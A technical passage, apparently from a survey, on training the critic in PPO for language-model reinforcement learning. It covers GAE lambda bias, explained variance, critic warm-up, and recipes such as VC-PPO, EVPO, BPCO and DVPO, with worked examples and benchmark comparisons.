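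| Tokens left | Weight of the reward at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% |

### A critic copied from a reward model

A reward model learns to score finished responses, so a critic copied from one has not been trained on partial responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that such a critic gives lower scores to earlier positions, which they attribute to the text being less complete there.

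Take a four-token response whose expected and actual reward is 0.8 at every point. No token makes the outcome better or worse, so every advantage should be 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, a copied critic might give these numbers instead:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
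| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

A critic that predicts 0.8 throughout gives an advantage of 0 everywhere, at any $\lambda$.

Yuan and colleagues saw their policy's responses become much shorter at the start of training, which they attribute to the inflated advantages of early tokens. That cannot be the full explanation, since the advantages are even larger at $\lambda = 1$, where the error averages out. The effect on the policy depends on the relative advantages of the possible next tokens at a given position.

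Suppose the critic's prediction rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 tokens, and the policy could stop halfway, where the prediction is 0.5, and still earn 0.8. Stopping there gets an advantage of 0.3, because the reward arrives at once. At $\lambda = 0.95$, continuing gets only about 0.012, because GAE shrinks the later rises in the prediction. The update therefore favors stopping, even though both options earn the same reward. At $\lambda = 1$, both get an advantage of 0.3, so the update doesn't favor the shorter response.

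Normalising the advantages can make such errors worse. Subtracting the average from the four advantages at $\lambda = 0.95$ leaves 0.28, 0.10, −0.09 and −0.29, so PPO would now discourage the last two tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation then stretches the range to about −1.4 to 1.3. The numbers would differ in a real batch, which contains many responses, but *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem late in training. Once the policy succeeds nearly every time, the true advantages are close to zero, and normalisation enlarges any remaining error.

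### Does an arbitrary critic add bias?

Yuan and colleagues train the critic with $\lambda = 1$ but compute the policy's advantages with a lower value. To justify this, they argue that plugging in an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their proof rewrites the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{l-1} G_l + \lambda^{n-1} G_n - V(s_t).$$

Here $G_n$ is the reward actually received until the end of the response. For $l < n$, $G_l$ is the reward over the next $l$ tokens plus the prediction $V(s_{t+l})$. The proof then removes $-V(s_t)$, which is a baseline and does not affect the average gradient.

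That step is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because every $G_l$ with $l < n$ still contains a prediction. Schulman and colleagues had already shown that an estimate of the form $Q - b$ leaves the gradient unbiased if $b$ depends only on what came before the token and $Q$ equals, on average, the true expected reward after the token. The baseline $V(s_t)$ meets the condition for $b$ no matter how inaccurate it is, but the shorter returns $G_l$ generally meet the condition for $Q$ only if the critic is correct.

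A small counterexample confirms this. The policy chooses A or B with equal probability, writes one more token, and receives 0.5 either way, so the true gradient is zero. The critic predicts 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Leaving out the baseline, which is the same for both tokens, the estimates are:

| λ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Average push on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
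| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The push at 0.95 is small, but it points the same way in every batch until the critic improves.

The recipe of Yuan and colleagues can still be good. Training the critic on actual returns keeps its earlier mistakes out of its targets, and a more accurate critic adds less bias at any $\lambda$. Some bias may also be worth accepting to reduce noise. In their tests, the policy scored 41.9% on the AIME mathematics competition with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99, and 29.4% with 1.

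Qi and colleagues got the opposite result in a smaller test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, using a version of PPO that clips the change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio. Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but unstable at 0.99. One cause was that the critic predicted values outside the range 0 to 1, although the reward was always 0 or 1. Restricting its predictions to that range made training stable at 0.99, so how low $\lambda$ can safely go depends on the critic.

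They also adjusted $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of each response, following *VAPO*:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for the first token of a long response, regardless of the response's length. At the $\alpha$ used, 0.4, this weight is 8%. Training was faster than at $\lambda = 1$, and the policy overfitted less than at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99.

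### Explained variance

We cannot observe $e(s)$ directly because the true values are unknown. But *EVPO* proves that comparing the critic's predictions with the observed returns is enough to choose between the critic and a simple average, at least when $\lambda = 1$ and there is a single reward at the end.

Let $G$ be the return. It equals the true value of the state plus sampling noise, which comes from the policy's later random choices. Three variances matter:

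- $S$, the variance of true values across the states in the batch
- $N$, the variance of the sampling noise
- $E$, the variance of the critic's error.

The variance of the returns is $S + N$. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes the true value but adds the critic's error, so the variance of $G - V$ is $N + E$. Explained variance is therefore

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} = 1 - \frac{N + E}{S + N} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}.$$

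If the program instead uses the batch's average return as the baseline, the advantages have variance $S + N$, ignoring the noise in the average. The critic gives less noisy advantages than this baseline exactly when $E < S$, which is when the critic's explained variance is positive.

With $S = 0.04$ and $N = 0.16$, the average gives advantages with a variance of 0.20. Two critics compare with it as follows:

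| Critic's error variance | Explained variance | Variance of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | +0.15 | 0.17 |

A perfect critic would reach only 0.20 here, because no critic can predict sampling noise. A good critic can therefore get a low positive number on a task whose outcomes depend heavily on chance.

A critic with negative explained variance can still be useful. If the first critic's errors are unrelated to the true values, a baseline that weights the critic 31% and the average 69% lowers the variance to about 0.19, which is better than the average alone. Calculating the best weights requires knowing $S$ and $E$ separately, and both are unknown. *EVPO* therefore uses only the critic when explained variance is positive and only the average otherwise.

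### What explained variance misses

Explained variance is unaffected by a constant error, because adding a constant does not change a variance. If the better critic above also predicted 0.5 too much everywhere, its explained variance would still be +0.15, but its average squared advantage would rise from 0.17 to 0.42, more than twice the value for a critic that always predicts the batch average. Subtracting the mean advantage removes this problem at $\lambda = 1$.

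A constant critic error $c$ remains a problem at lower values of $\lambda$. It changes the advantage by $-c\lambda^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens from the current one to the end of the response, so the change is almost zero for early tokens and the full $-c$ for the last. If the critic predicts 0.5 too much and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of ending the response now is 0.5 too low, while the advantage of continuing for another 100 tokens is only 0.003 too low. PPO would train the policy to write longer responses regardless of whether they are better, and explained variance would not reveal the error.

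Explained variance also depends on which return is used to calculate it. Qi and colleagues found that it quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. It was high because they compared the critic's predictions with its usual target at $\lambda = 0.99$, which is partly made of the critic's own predictions. Explained variance is informative only when it compares predictions with the rewards actually received.

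A critic can also do well overall without distinguishing good tokens from bad ones within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a 4-billion-parameter model partway through mathematics solutions and had it finish each one several times. The share of correct endings often changed sharply from one step to the next, but the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. As training continued, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, which can by itself raise explained variance, but its predictions varied less within each response.

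Li and colleagues partly blame the critic's loss, since every position in a response has the same target. For $T$ predictions $v_t$ with average $\bar v$ and a final reward $R$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

so the loss penalises any variation within a response. This cannot be the whole cause, because the true values still minimise the average loss over many responses. They also found that neighbouring positions produce very similar gradients, so training on all of them adds little information. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per response, its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

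Improving the critic's explained variance may not improve the policy at all. In a 122-billion-parameter run with an untrained critic, Yang and colleagues measured an initial explained variance of −33.6, so the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. In separate tests on a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the training data needed attention instead.

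### EVPO's experiments

*EVPO* first tested whether a bad critic harms the policy. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned Sokoban with PPO, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about 150 steps. During this period, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and unstable. Early training alone could explain these results, so *EVPO* also tested the effect with a direct intervention.

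In one experiment, a model was trained on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid without falling into holes, until it converged. Training then continued for 150 steps with random noise added to every critic prediction. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average size of a true value was about 0.5. Performance worsened with each increase in noise, and the policy collapsed completely at 10.

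This is good evidence that critic noise causes harm, but it does not show that the harm begins at zero explained variance, because with rewards this small, noise of 10 pushes explained variance below −300. The experiment also tests only random noise, whereas a poorly trained critic makes systematic errors.

The 200-step critic warm-up and the temporary use of the batch average also reduced the critic's early influence. The critic kept learning in the background while the batch average was in use. Both interventions made learning faster and more stable than ordinary PPO. The warm-up was as long as a whole standard FrozenLake run, so it used far more sampled games, whereas the batch average needed no extra games.

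The main experiment compared the switching rule with PPO and GRPO on four tasks. WebShop asks the model to find and buy a product on a simulated shopping site, and the mathematics task used a 7-billion-parameter model. These are the best success rates that each method reached during training:

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
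| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| *EVPO* | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The critic clearly helped in the three multi-turn tasks, and GRPO barely learned Sokoban. On mathematics, the gap between PPO and GRPO was about 3 answers out of 512, so neither was better. The test sets had only 32 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem, and reporting the best checkpoint favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

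In three of the tasks, the switching rule used the batch average often at first and less later. On FrozenLake, it used the average more again around step 80, when progress stalled. Of the switching thresholds tested (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2), zero worked best. Higher thresholds led to collapse late in training, while lower ones slowed the early stages.

The proof guarantees advantages no noisier than those of the better baseline, but only if the true explained variance is known. In practice, the program estimates explained variance from a limited number of responses and will sometimes choose the worse baseline. None of the tasks used a learned reward model, so the results may not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

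### The case for dropping the critic

The simplest argument against using a critic is that it takes a lot of compute. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) describes the field's move away from critics as largely pragmatic, both for this reason and because critics often fail when a long response gets only one reward.

Larger critics do not solve the accuracy problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed policy would succeed. Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and results at every size varied sharply across ten random seeds.

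GRPO's average is also a more accurate baseline than the one in *EVPO*'s formula if the program computes explained variance over many prompts at once. Suppose true values have a variance of 0.04, of which 0.03 comes from some prompts being easier than others. A critic with an error variance of 0.02 then has an explained variance of +0.10, so it is more accurate than the average of the whole batch. But it is less accurate than an average over many responses to the same prompt, which accounts for the prompt's difficulty and has an error variance of only 0.01.

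The group average has a lower error variance than the critic only if it includes enough responses. With $K$ other responses to the same prompt, its error variance is $0.01 + 0.17/K$, which is 0.031 for $K = 8$ and 0.015 for $K = 32$. The critic's error variance is 0.02.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied a similar trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between its average gradient and the true one, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much its gradient varies between samples. With $B$ responses in a batch, the expected cosine is approximately

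$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group average gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 100 responses, the cosine is 0.57 for the critic and 0.45 for the group average. With 4,000 responses, it is 0.79 for the critic and 0.95 for the group average. The two methods are equal at about 430 responses. Beyond that, the group average does better, because the critic's bias keeps its cosine below 0.8 however large the batch.

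The runs mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO, though it clearly beat only the version that relied most heavily on the critic's later predictions.

### The case for keeping it

Newer critics may avoid some of the failures that led developers to stop using critics. Shan and colleagues had their critic write out its reasoning before rating a partial response from 0 to 10. The critic's accuracy improved with size and varied less between seeds, and in the long run the policy did better on mathematics than it did with an ordinary critic or no critic. They also tried using the average reward of eight responses as the prediction for every point in a response, but found it inadequate. However,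 a critic that writes out its reasoning must generate text for each segment it judges.

Liu and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter critics on different responses to each prompt and averaged their predictions to guide a 14-billion-parameter policy. Compared with standard PPO, peak memory fell by 20% and performance rose by about 3%. They also ignored advantages where the two critics agreed closely, so the performance gain may not come from the critics' predictions alone.

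A critic also removes the need to sample many responses to each prompt. Qi and colleagues compared GRPO-style training, which used 16 responses per prompt, with training that used their improved critic and one response per prompt. Both used the same total number of responses. Training with the critic did better on two mathematics models and about as well on a third. Part of the advantage may come from the single-response runs covering 16 times as many prompts per batch. The comparison also excluded the compute used to train the critic.

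Wei and colleagues compared both the performance and the computing use of PPO and GRPO when training a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a Linux terminal. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts. PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, the methods tied, but GRPO used 18–29% less computing.

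These critics had favourable conditions because they trained before the policy did and could see the tests used for grading. Each terminal setting also had only one training run. However, the GPU-hours exclude the processor time of the test environments, which grows with the number of attempts. Where each attempt is slow or expensive, a critic would save more than these figures suggest.

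## Training the critic before the policy

A critic's predictions are usually worst at the start of a run, because the critic has not yet learned what rewards to expect from the policy's responses. The policy already writes good responses after SFT, and updates based on poor predictions can make them worse. Critic warm-up trains the critic first while keeping the policy fixed.

### Which weights to start from

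A reward model is a plausible starting point for a critic because it already reads responses and produces scores on the right scale, but it has learned to score only finished responses. A critic must also evaluate unfinished ones. It should give a high value to an answer that breaks off mid-sentence if the policy will probably finish it well, even though a reward model should give the same text a low score.

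| Starting weights | What the critic already has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | the scale of the rewards, and a sense of what makes a finished response good | training on partial responses |
| SFT model with a new output layer | the policy's own knowledge of how responses continue | any knowledge of rewards |
| Critic from an earlier run | training on partial responses | a match with the new policy, and possibly with the new reward |

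When the critic starts from an SFT model, its first predictions depend largely on how the new output layer is initialized. If the layer's weights are random, the predictions are arbitrary and can be far outside the range of possible rewards. If the weights are all zero, the critic predicts 0 everywhere and its explained variance is zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the only harm this does is to leave the rewards without a baseline.

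*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared two of these options for an image generator trained with PPO. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, and the reward model scores only the final image. The generator reached a reward of 0.350 when the reward model also served as the critic, and 0.391 when the critic started from the generator's weights. As the critic, the reward model had to score blurry, half-finished images, which resembles the problem with partial text. The two critics also had different architectures, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap.

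### The procedure

A typical warm-up works like this:

1. Keep the policy's weights fixed, either by skipping its update or by setting its gradient to zero.
2. Sample responses to the training prompts and score them as in ordinary PPO.
3. Record the critic's predictions for these new responses and compare them with the rewards.
4. Train the critic to predict the full return from each token onwards ($\lambda = 1$).
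5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the predictions for new responses stop improving.
6. Save the critic and start updating the policy.

Comparing predictions with rewards before training on a batch makes every batch a fair test, because the critic has not seen those responses yet.

Full returns matter most when the critic is untrained. Suppose it predicts 0 everywhere and a 1,000-token response earns a reward of 1. With full returns, the target is 1 at every token, but with $\lambda = 0.95$ it is close to 0 except near the end. The first round would then raise the critic's predictions for little more than the last few dozen tokens, and later rounds would slowly extend the increase to earlier tokens.

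A fixed policy also makes the critic easier to train. The true value of each partial response stays the same, so more data brings the critic closer to it. Old responses remain valid, so the critic can train on them more than once. If the policy is still identical to the reference model, the KL penalty is zero, and the return from every token is the final score.

A warm-up step is not much faster than an ordinary PPO step, because the policy still has to generate the responses, which is usually the slow part. But every run that starts from the same policy and uses the same reward can reuse one saved critic. Yuan and colleagues saved critics from several points in the warm-up and loaded them for their later experiments.

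### When to stop

Yuan and colleagues recommend training the critic until the value loss and explained variance reach "sufficiently low values", and *VAPO* repeats this wording. The wording is right for the loss, but explained variance as usually defined should be high. A developer who followed the instruction literally would stop before the critic had learned anything. The advice makes sense if "low" refers to the variance the critic leaves unexplained.

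No single target suits every task, because even a perfect critic cannot predict the policy's later random choices. In the earlier example, a perfect critic's explained variance was only 0.20. Waiting until both measures level off on new responses is therefore better than aiming for a fixed number.

Explained variance also misses constant errors, so it helps to check averages. For responses of at least 500 tokens, the critic's average prediction after 500 tokens should match the average final reward of those responses. Repeating this check at several lengths would reveal the upward slope typical of a critic copied from a reward model.

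The length of the warm-up varies widely between recipes. *EVPO* used 200 steps for its small game-playing models, while Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, used 30 steps for models with 9 billion parameters. These are some of the published settings:

| Source | Warm-up | Critic's learning rate relative to the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 steps | 2 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 steps of 512 or 1,024 responses | 2 times |
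| Qi and colleagues, small test | none | 10 times |
| Yang and colleagues | one pass through 14,601 tasks, then 2 more batches | 15 times |

The critic can usually use a higher learning rate than the policy because it learns by ordinary regression. When Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate on a 27-billion-parameter model, its explained variance first rose above zero at training step 30 instead of step 50, but the reward did not improve.

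A longer warm-up is not always better. Yuan and colleagues compared three lengths by training the policy for 100 steps after each:

| Warm-up steps | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 48.5 | 8.6 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 48.4 | 8.9 |

The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers think the critic first learned the overall range of the rewards and later learned which tokens make success more likely. They cite these results as evidence that the slower stage matters. They suggest that the critic overfitted after 100 steps, but between 100 and 150 steps only the AIME score fell by more than 0.1 points. AIME is a small test, so the drop could be noise.

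Liang and colleagues kept all other settings the same and also included a run without warm-up. They used GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects and arrangement that the prompt asks for:

| Warm-up iterations | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.542 |
| 15 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.614 |
| 100 | 0.593 |

Every warm-up helped, and the shortest helped most. GRPO scored 0.589 on the same model, so PPO beat it only with a warm-up. If the warm-up counted towards the 300 iterations of each run, the longest one left only 200 for the policy, which could explain why longer warm-ups helped less. Image generators also differ from language models, so the best warm-up length may not carry over.

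Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a critic warm-up in their small mathematics test. The run had only 1,460 problems and generated 1,024 responses per iteration, so the critic saw most problems again within a few iterations. It could probably catch up quickly without a warm-up, and the run lasted 1,500 iterations. In their larger experiments, they trained the critic alone for the first 15 iterations.

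### VC-PPO and the collapse of long responses

Yuan and colleagues developed value pretraining after ordinary PPO failed to train a model to write long solutions to mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on a few dozen examples of the format they wanted, then began reinforcement learning. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or −1. They used no KL penalty.

With ordinary PPO, accuracy and response length fell together. The answer checker did not score short responses higher, so the researchers attributed the shortening to inflated advantages for early tokens. After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

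Their full method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), also uses separate values of $\lambda$. The critic trains on full returns, while the policy's advantages use a value below 1. The paper reports that these changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but the two runs had different length limits. Ordinary PPO could write up to about 8,000 tokens and VC-PPO up to about 16,000. These are the scores when every method had the shorter limit:

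| Method | Critic's start | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | reward model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | value pretraining | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | value pretraining | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| GRPO | no critic | – | – | 35.8 |

The $\lambda$ values in the two VC-PPO rows are inferred from a separate test of the policy's $\lambda$, which contains the same AIME scores. If they are right, value pretraining alone does not explain the rise from 5.6 to 29.4, because the critic's targets and the policy's advantages also changed. The drop from 60% to 11% in *VAPO* is a cleaner measurement of the effect of value pretraining, because only that step was left out.

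The separate test also tried lower values of $\lambda$ for the policy, with AIME scores of 41.3 at 0.95 and 34.3 at 0.9. At 0.95, the final reward has practically no weight in the advantages of tokens more than a few hundred places from the end, so PPO had to rely on the critic's predictions for most of a long solution. The policy is unlikely to have improved this much unless the critic had learned something useful about partial solutions.

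### T1 and a critic from an earlier run

Yang and colleagues took the critic for their 122-billion-parameter terminal model from an earlier run, in which they trained the policy and the critic together for one pass through 14,601 tasks and then discarded the policy. They did not freeze the policy during this warm-up, but the main run started from the original SFT model, so the discarded updates could not harm it.

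The new run loaded only the critic's weights, without the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. It then trained the critic on two batches of new attempts before the policy began to learn. The critic had to adjust because the reward in the earlier tasks indicated only success or failure, while the new tasks gave 0.05 for each automated check that an attempt passed.

After this warm-up, the critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In the run mentioned earlier, which had no critic warm-up, it began at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. If 20% of attempts earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, the returns would have a standard deviation of 0.4. An explained variance of −33.6 would then mean that the critic's errors had a standard deviation of about 2.4, more than twice the maximum reward.

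The two runs are not a clean test of warm-up. They also differed in their rewards, tasks, initialisation and in whether training reused the routing choices made during generation. (The model contains many "expert" subnetworks, and a router selects a few of them for each token.)

The reward alone could account for much of the difference in explained variance. The median task in the new run had four checks, so an attempt at it could earn at most 0.2, while an attempt at a task with 20 checks could earn 1. A critic could therefore predict much of the variation in reward by estimating the number of checks from the task description, without judging the attempt. It could not do this if the reward depended only on success or failure.

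The main run raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. There was no matching run without the warm-up, so its contribution to this gain is unknown.

### Collapse and restart

A warm-up fits the critic to the starting policy. Once the policy changes, the true values change too, so the critic has to continue training to track them.

Lin and colleagues noticed that their critic's loss rose sharply before or during the collapses in their PPO runs. They tried higher and lower learning rates for the critic, as well as rates that rose or fell during training, without much improvement. They then tried restarting:

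1. Go back to the policy from three iterations before the collapse.
2. Replace the critic with a newly initialised one.
3. Train only the critic for one iteration.
4. Resume ordinary PPO.

The policy reached a much higher reward than before, but training still tended to collapse after 10 to 20 iterations. One iteration is a very short warm-up for a new critic, so a longer one might have worked better. It is unclear whether the critic caused the original collapses. A policy that suddenly starts refusing prompts gets very different rewards, which would raise the critic's loss even if the problem began elsewhere.

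### EasyPPO and instability after warm-up

Zhou and colleagues gave every method in their experiments the same 30-step warm-up and trained with $\lambda = 1$, but each baseline still collapsed on at least one task. They identified two causes in how the critic learned and changed its training in three ways.

Training programs usually cut off a response when it reaches a length limit. Some then leave these truncated responses out of the update, because an unfinished answer may get a low reward even if its reasoning was good. Zhou and colleagues found that leaving them out of the critic's training as well can make the policy write more unfinished responses.

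Suppose the policy uses two approaches equally often. A short approach always finishes and earns 0.6. A long approach finishes only 10% of the time, earning 0.9 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. The short approach is clearly better, with an average reward of 0.6 against 0.09. The push on the long approach depends on who sees the truncated responses:

| Truncated responses left out of | Critic's prediction for the prompt | Average push on the long approach's logit |
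|---|---|---|
| neither update | 0.345 | −0.13 |
| both updates | 0.627 | +0.01 |
| only the policy update | 0.345 | −0.05 |

A critic trained only on finished responses learns the average reward of those responses. If a short approach earns slightly less than that average, PPO moves the policy towards a longer approach, even if the longer one is truncated more often. Including truncated responses in the critic's training data corrects this.

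Training runs on open-ended programming problems followed the same pattern. When the researchers excluded truncated responses from both the policy and critic updates, nearly all responses eventually reached the 32,768-token limit. When they included truncated responses in both updates, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Excluding them from only the policy update worked best, though the reward still dropped around step 160.

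**Noisy prompts.** Some prompts have much more variable rewards than others, and these can dominate the critic's updates. The critic's gradient for one response is proportional to its error, $V - R$. For a given prompt, the average square of this error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V-R)^2\big] = (V-\bar R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward. As the critic improves, the first term shrinks and the variance remains. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, an accurate critic still gets gradients about five times as large from the second. They cancel out over many responses, but not within one batch.

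Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which they keep above a minimum to avoid very large weights. In principle, this does not change the best prediction for each prompt. But estimating the standard deviation takes many responses per prompt (the experiments used 16 or 32), so the method loses the critic's advantage of needing only one. They suggest estimating the standard deviation before training instead, but have not tested this.

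**Smaller critic batches.** They also split each batch into four parts and update the critic after each. The program caps the norm of every gradient, so one extreme response can shrink the contribution of all the others in its part. Splitting a batch of 512 responses into parts of 128 limits this effect to fewer responses, but smaller parts average out less noise. In a test of different sizes, more parts made explained variance turn positive sooner, but splitting the batch into four or eight gave the highest values later in training.

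The changes seem to depend on one another. Without the adjustment for noisy prompts, performance dropped temporarily when the critic trained on the whole batch and collapsed permanently when the batch was split into four.

The full method did not collapse on any of the three tasks. These are its improvements in the best validation score, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Over ordinary PPO | Over the next-best method |
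|---|---|---|
| Open-ended programming | 1.92 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 3.74 | 0.89 |

The gains in the best score are small, so the main benefit is stability. The main comparison used only one run per method and task. In a further programming test with three runs per method, none of the *EasyPPO* runs collapsed, but two of the three runs that only left truncated responses out of the policy update did. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often either method fails.

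The experiments provide another reason not to judge a critic by explained variance alone. In one of the other methods, explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because the collapsed policy had become easy to predict.

### BPCO and limits on the critic's predictions

Qi and colleagues combined several fixes in a recipe called Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). It trains the critic on full returns, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of each response, leaves advantages unnormalised and limits how far the policy can change each token's probability. It also keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. If $z$ is the raw output of the critic's last layer, the prediction is

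$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\Big).$$

An output of zero puts the prediction in the middle of the range, and every output keeps it within that range. This bound limits the damage an untrained critic can do. If rewards are 0 or 1 and 20% of responses succeed, the critic's explained variance cannot fall below about −3.1, whatever its weights are.

The researchers compared BPCO with an ordinary critic that had the same 15-iteration warm-up, full returns and length-adjusted $\lambda$, but used unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with the ordinary critic stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, while BPCO's policy ended with a much higher score. The warm-up evidently did not make up for the unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter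 model, removing the bound on predictions slowed learning and lowered the AIME score, while restoring normalisation had only a modest effect.

BPCO can also give the critic information that the policy does not receive, such as the correct answer to a math problem. This makes the value of a partial solution easier to predict without changing it. The extra information sped up learning and improved the AIME score when training used about 40,000 problems. When training used only 1,460, the policy still learned faster but began to overfit sooner. On open-ended prompts that another model graded against a list of criteria, giving the critic those criteria raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

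The bound is harder to apply in ordinary RLHF. A learned reward model has no natural highest or lowest score, so a developer would have to clip its scores to a chosen range. The KL penalty can also push the return slightly outside that range.

### Training the critic once and freezing it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* and stopped training the critic once the policy began to learn. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains a value model on existing scored responses, then freezes it. After each token, the value model predicts how good the finished response will be. It also takes as input a few of the policy's other responses, which are meant to indicate what kind of policy it is evaluating. During reinforcement learning, its predictions serve directly as the advantages, so DVPO needs neither a reward model nor a trainable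 critic.

The results are good on benchmarks where another language model judges the responses:

| Starting model | Arena-Hard: PPO | Arena-Hard: DVPO | AlpacaEval 2: PPO | AlpacaEval 2: DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.4 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

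DVPO also used 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time. The gains over PPO were large only for the two instruction-tuned models.

Huang and colleagues argue that a critic trained during PPO adds no information, because the reward model that provides its training signal never receives new human judgements. The critic does get no new human judgements, but it also learns from the policy's new responses, which show how the *current* policy tends to complete a partial response. The paper's proof of equivalence assumes that the frozen model's predictions are already close to the true values for the policy being trained. The main question is whether they stay close as the policy changes.

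Suppose a policy can solve a problem with an easy method or a hard one. At first it succeeds 50% of the time with the easy method and 30% with the hard one. After some training, these figures rise to 60% and 80%. A value model frozen at the start would still assign the easy method a higher value. In PPO with $\lambda = 1$, the rewards would still reflect the change even if the critic were out of date. DVPO has no rewards during policy training that could correct the mistake.

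The value model predicted human preferences better than PPO's critic. On held-out data from the same collection as its training data, it was right 68.1% of the time with Llama 3 8B, compared with 60.6% for the critic. On a different dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. But the responses in these tests did not come from the policy the critic was trained on, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model would give better advantages late in training.

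Huang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance from a fixed value model may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggest updating the model periodically with new preference data. A developer could also update it with the policy's latest responses, scored by a reward model. This would require no new human labels, but it would bring back much of the critic training that DVPO was designed to avoid.

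## Using the supervised gradient and critic warm-up in one run

A developer can train the critic alone at first, then add a supervised gradient once the policy starts to learn. At least three published recipes from 2023 and 2024 combined the two techniques this way. None of the three teams switched each one on and off independently, so most of what follows about how the techniques interact is inference.

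### Three recipes from 2023 and 2024

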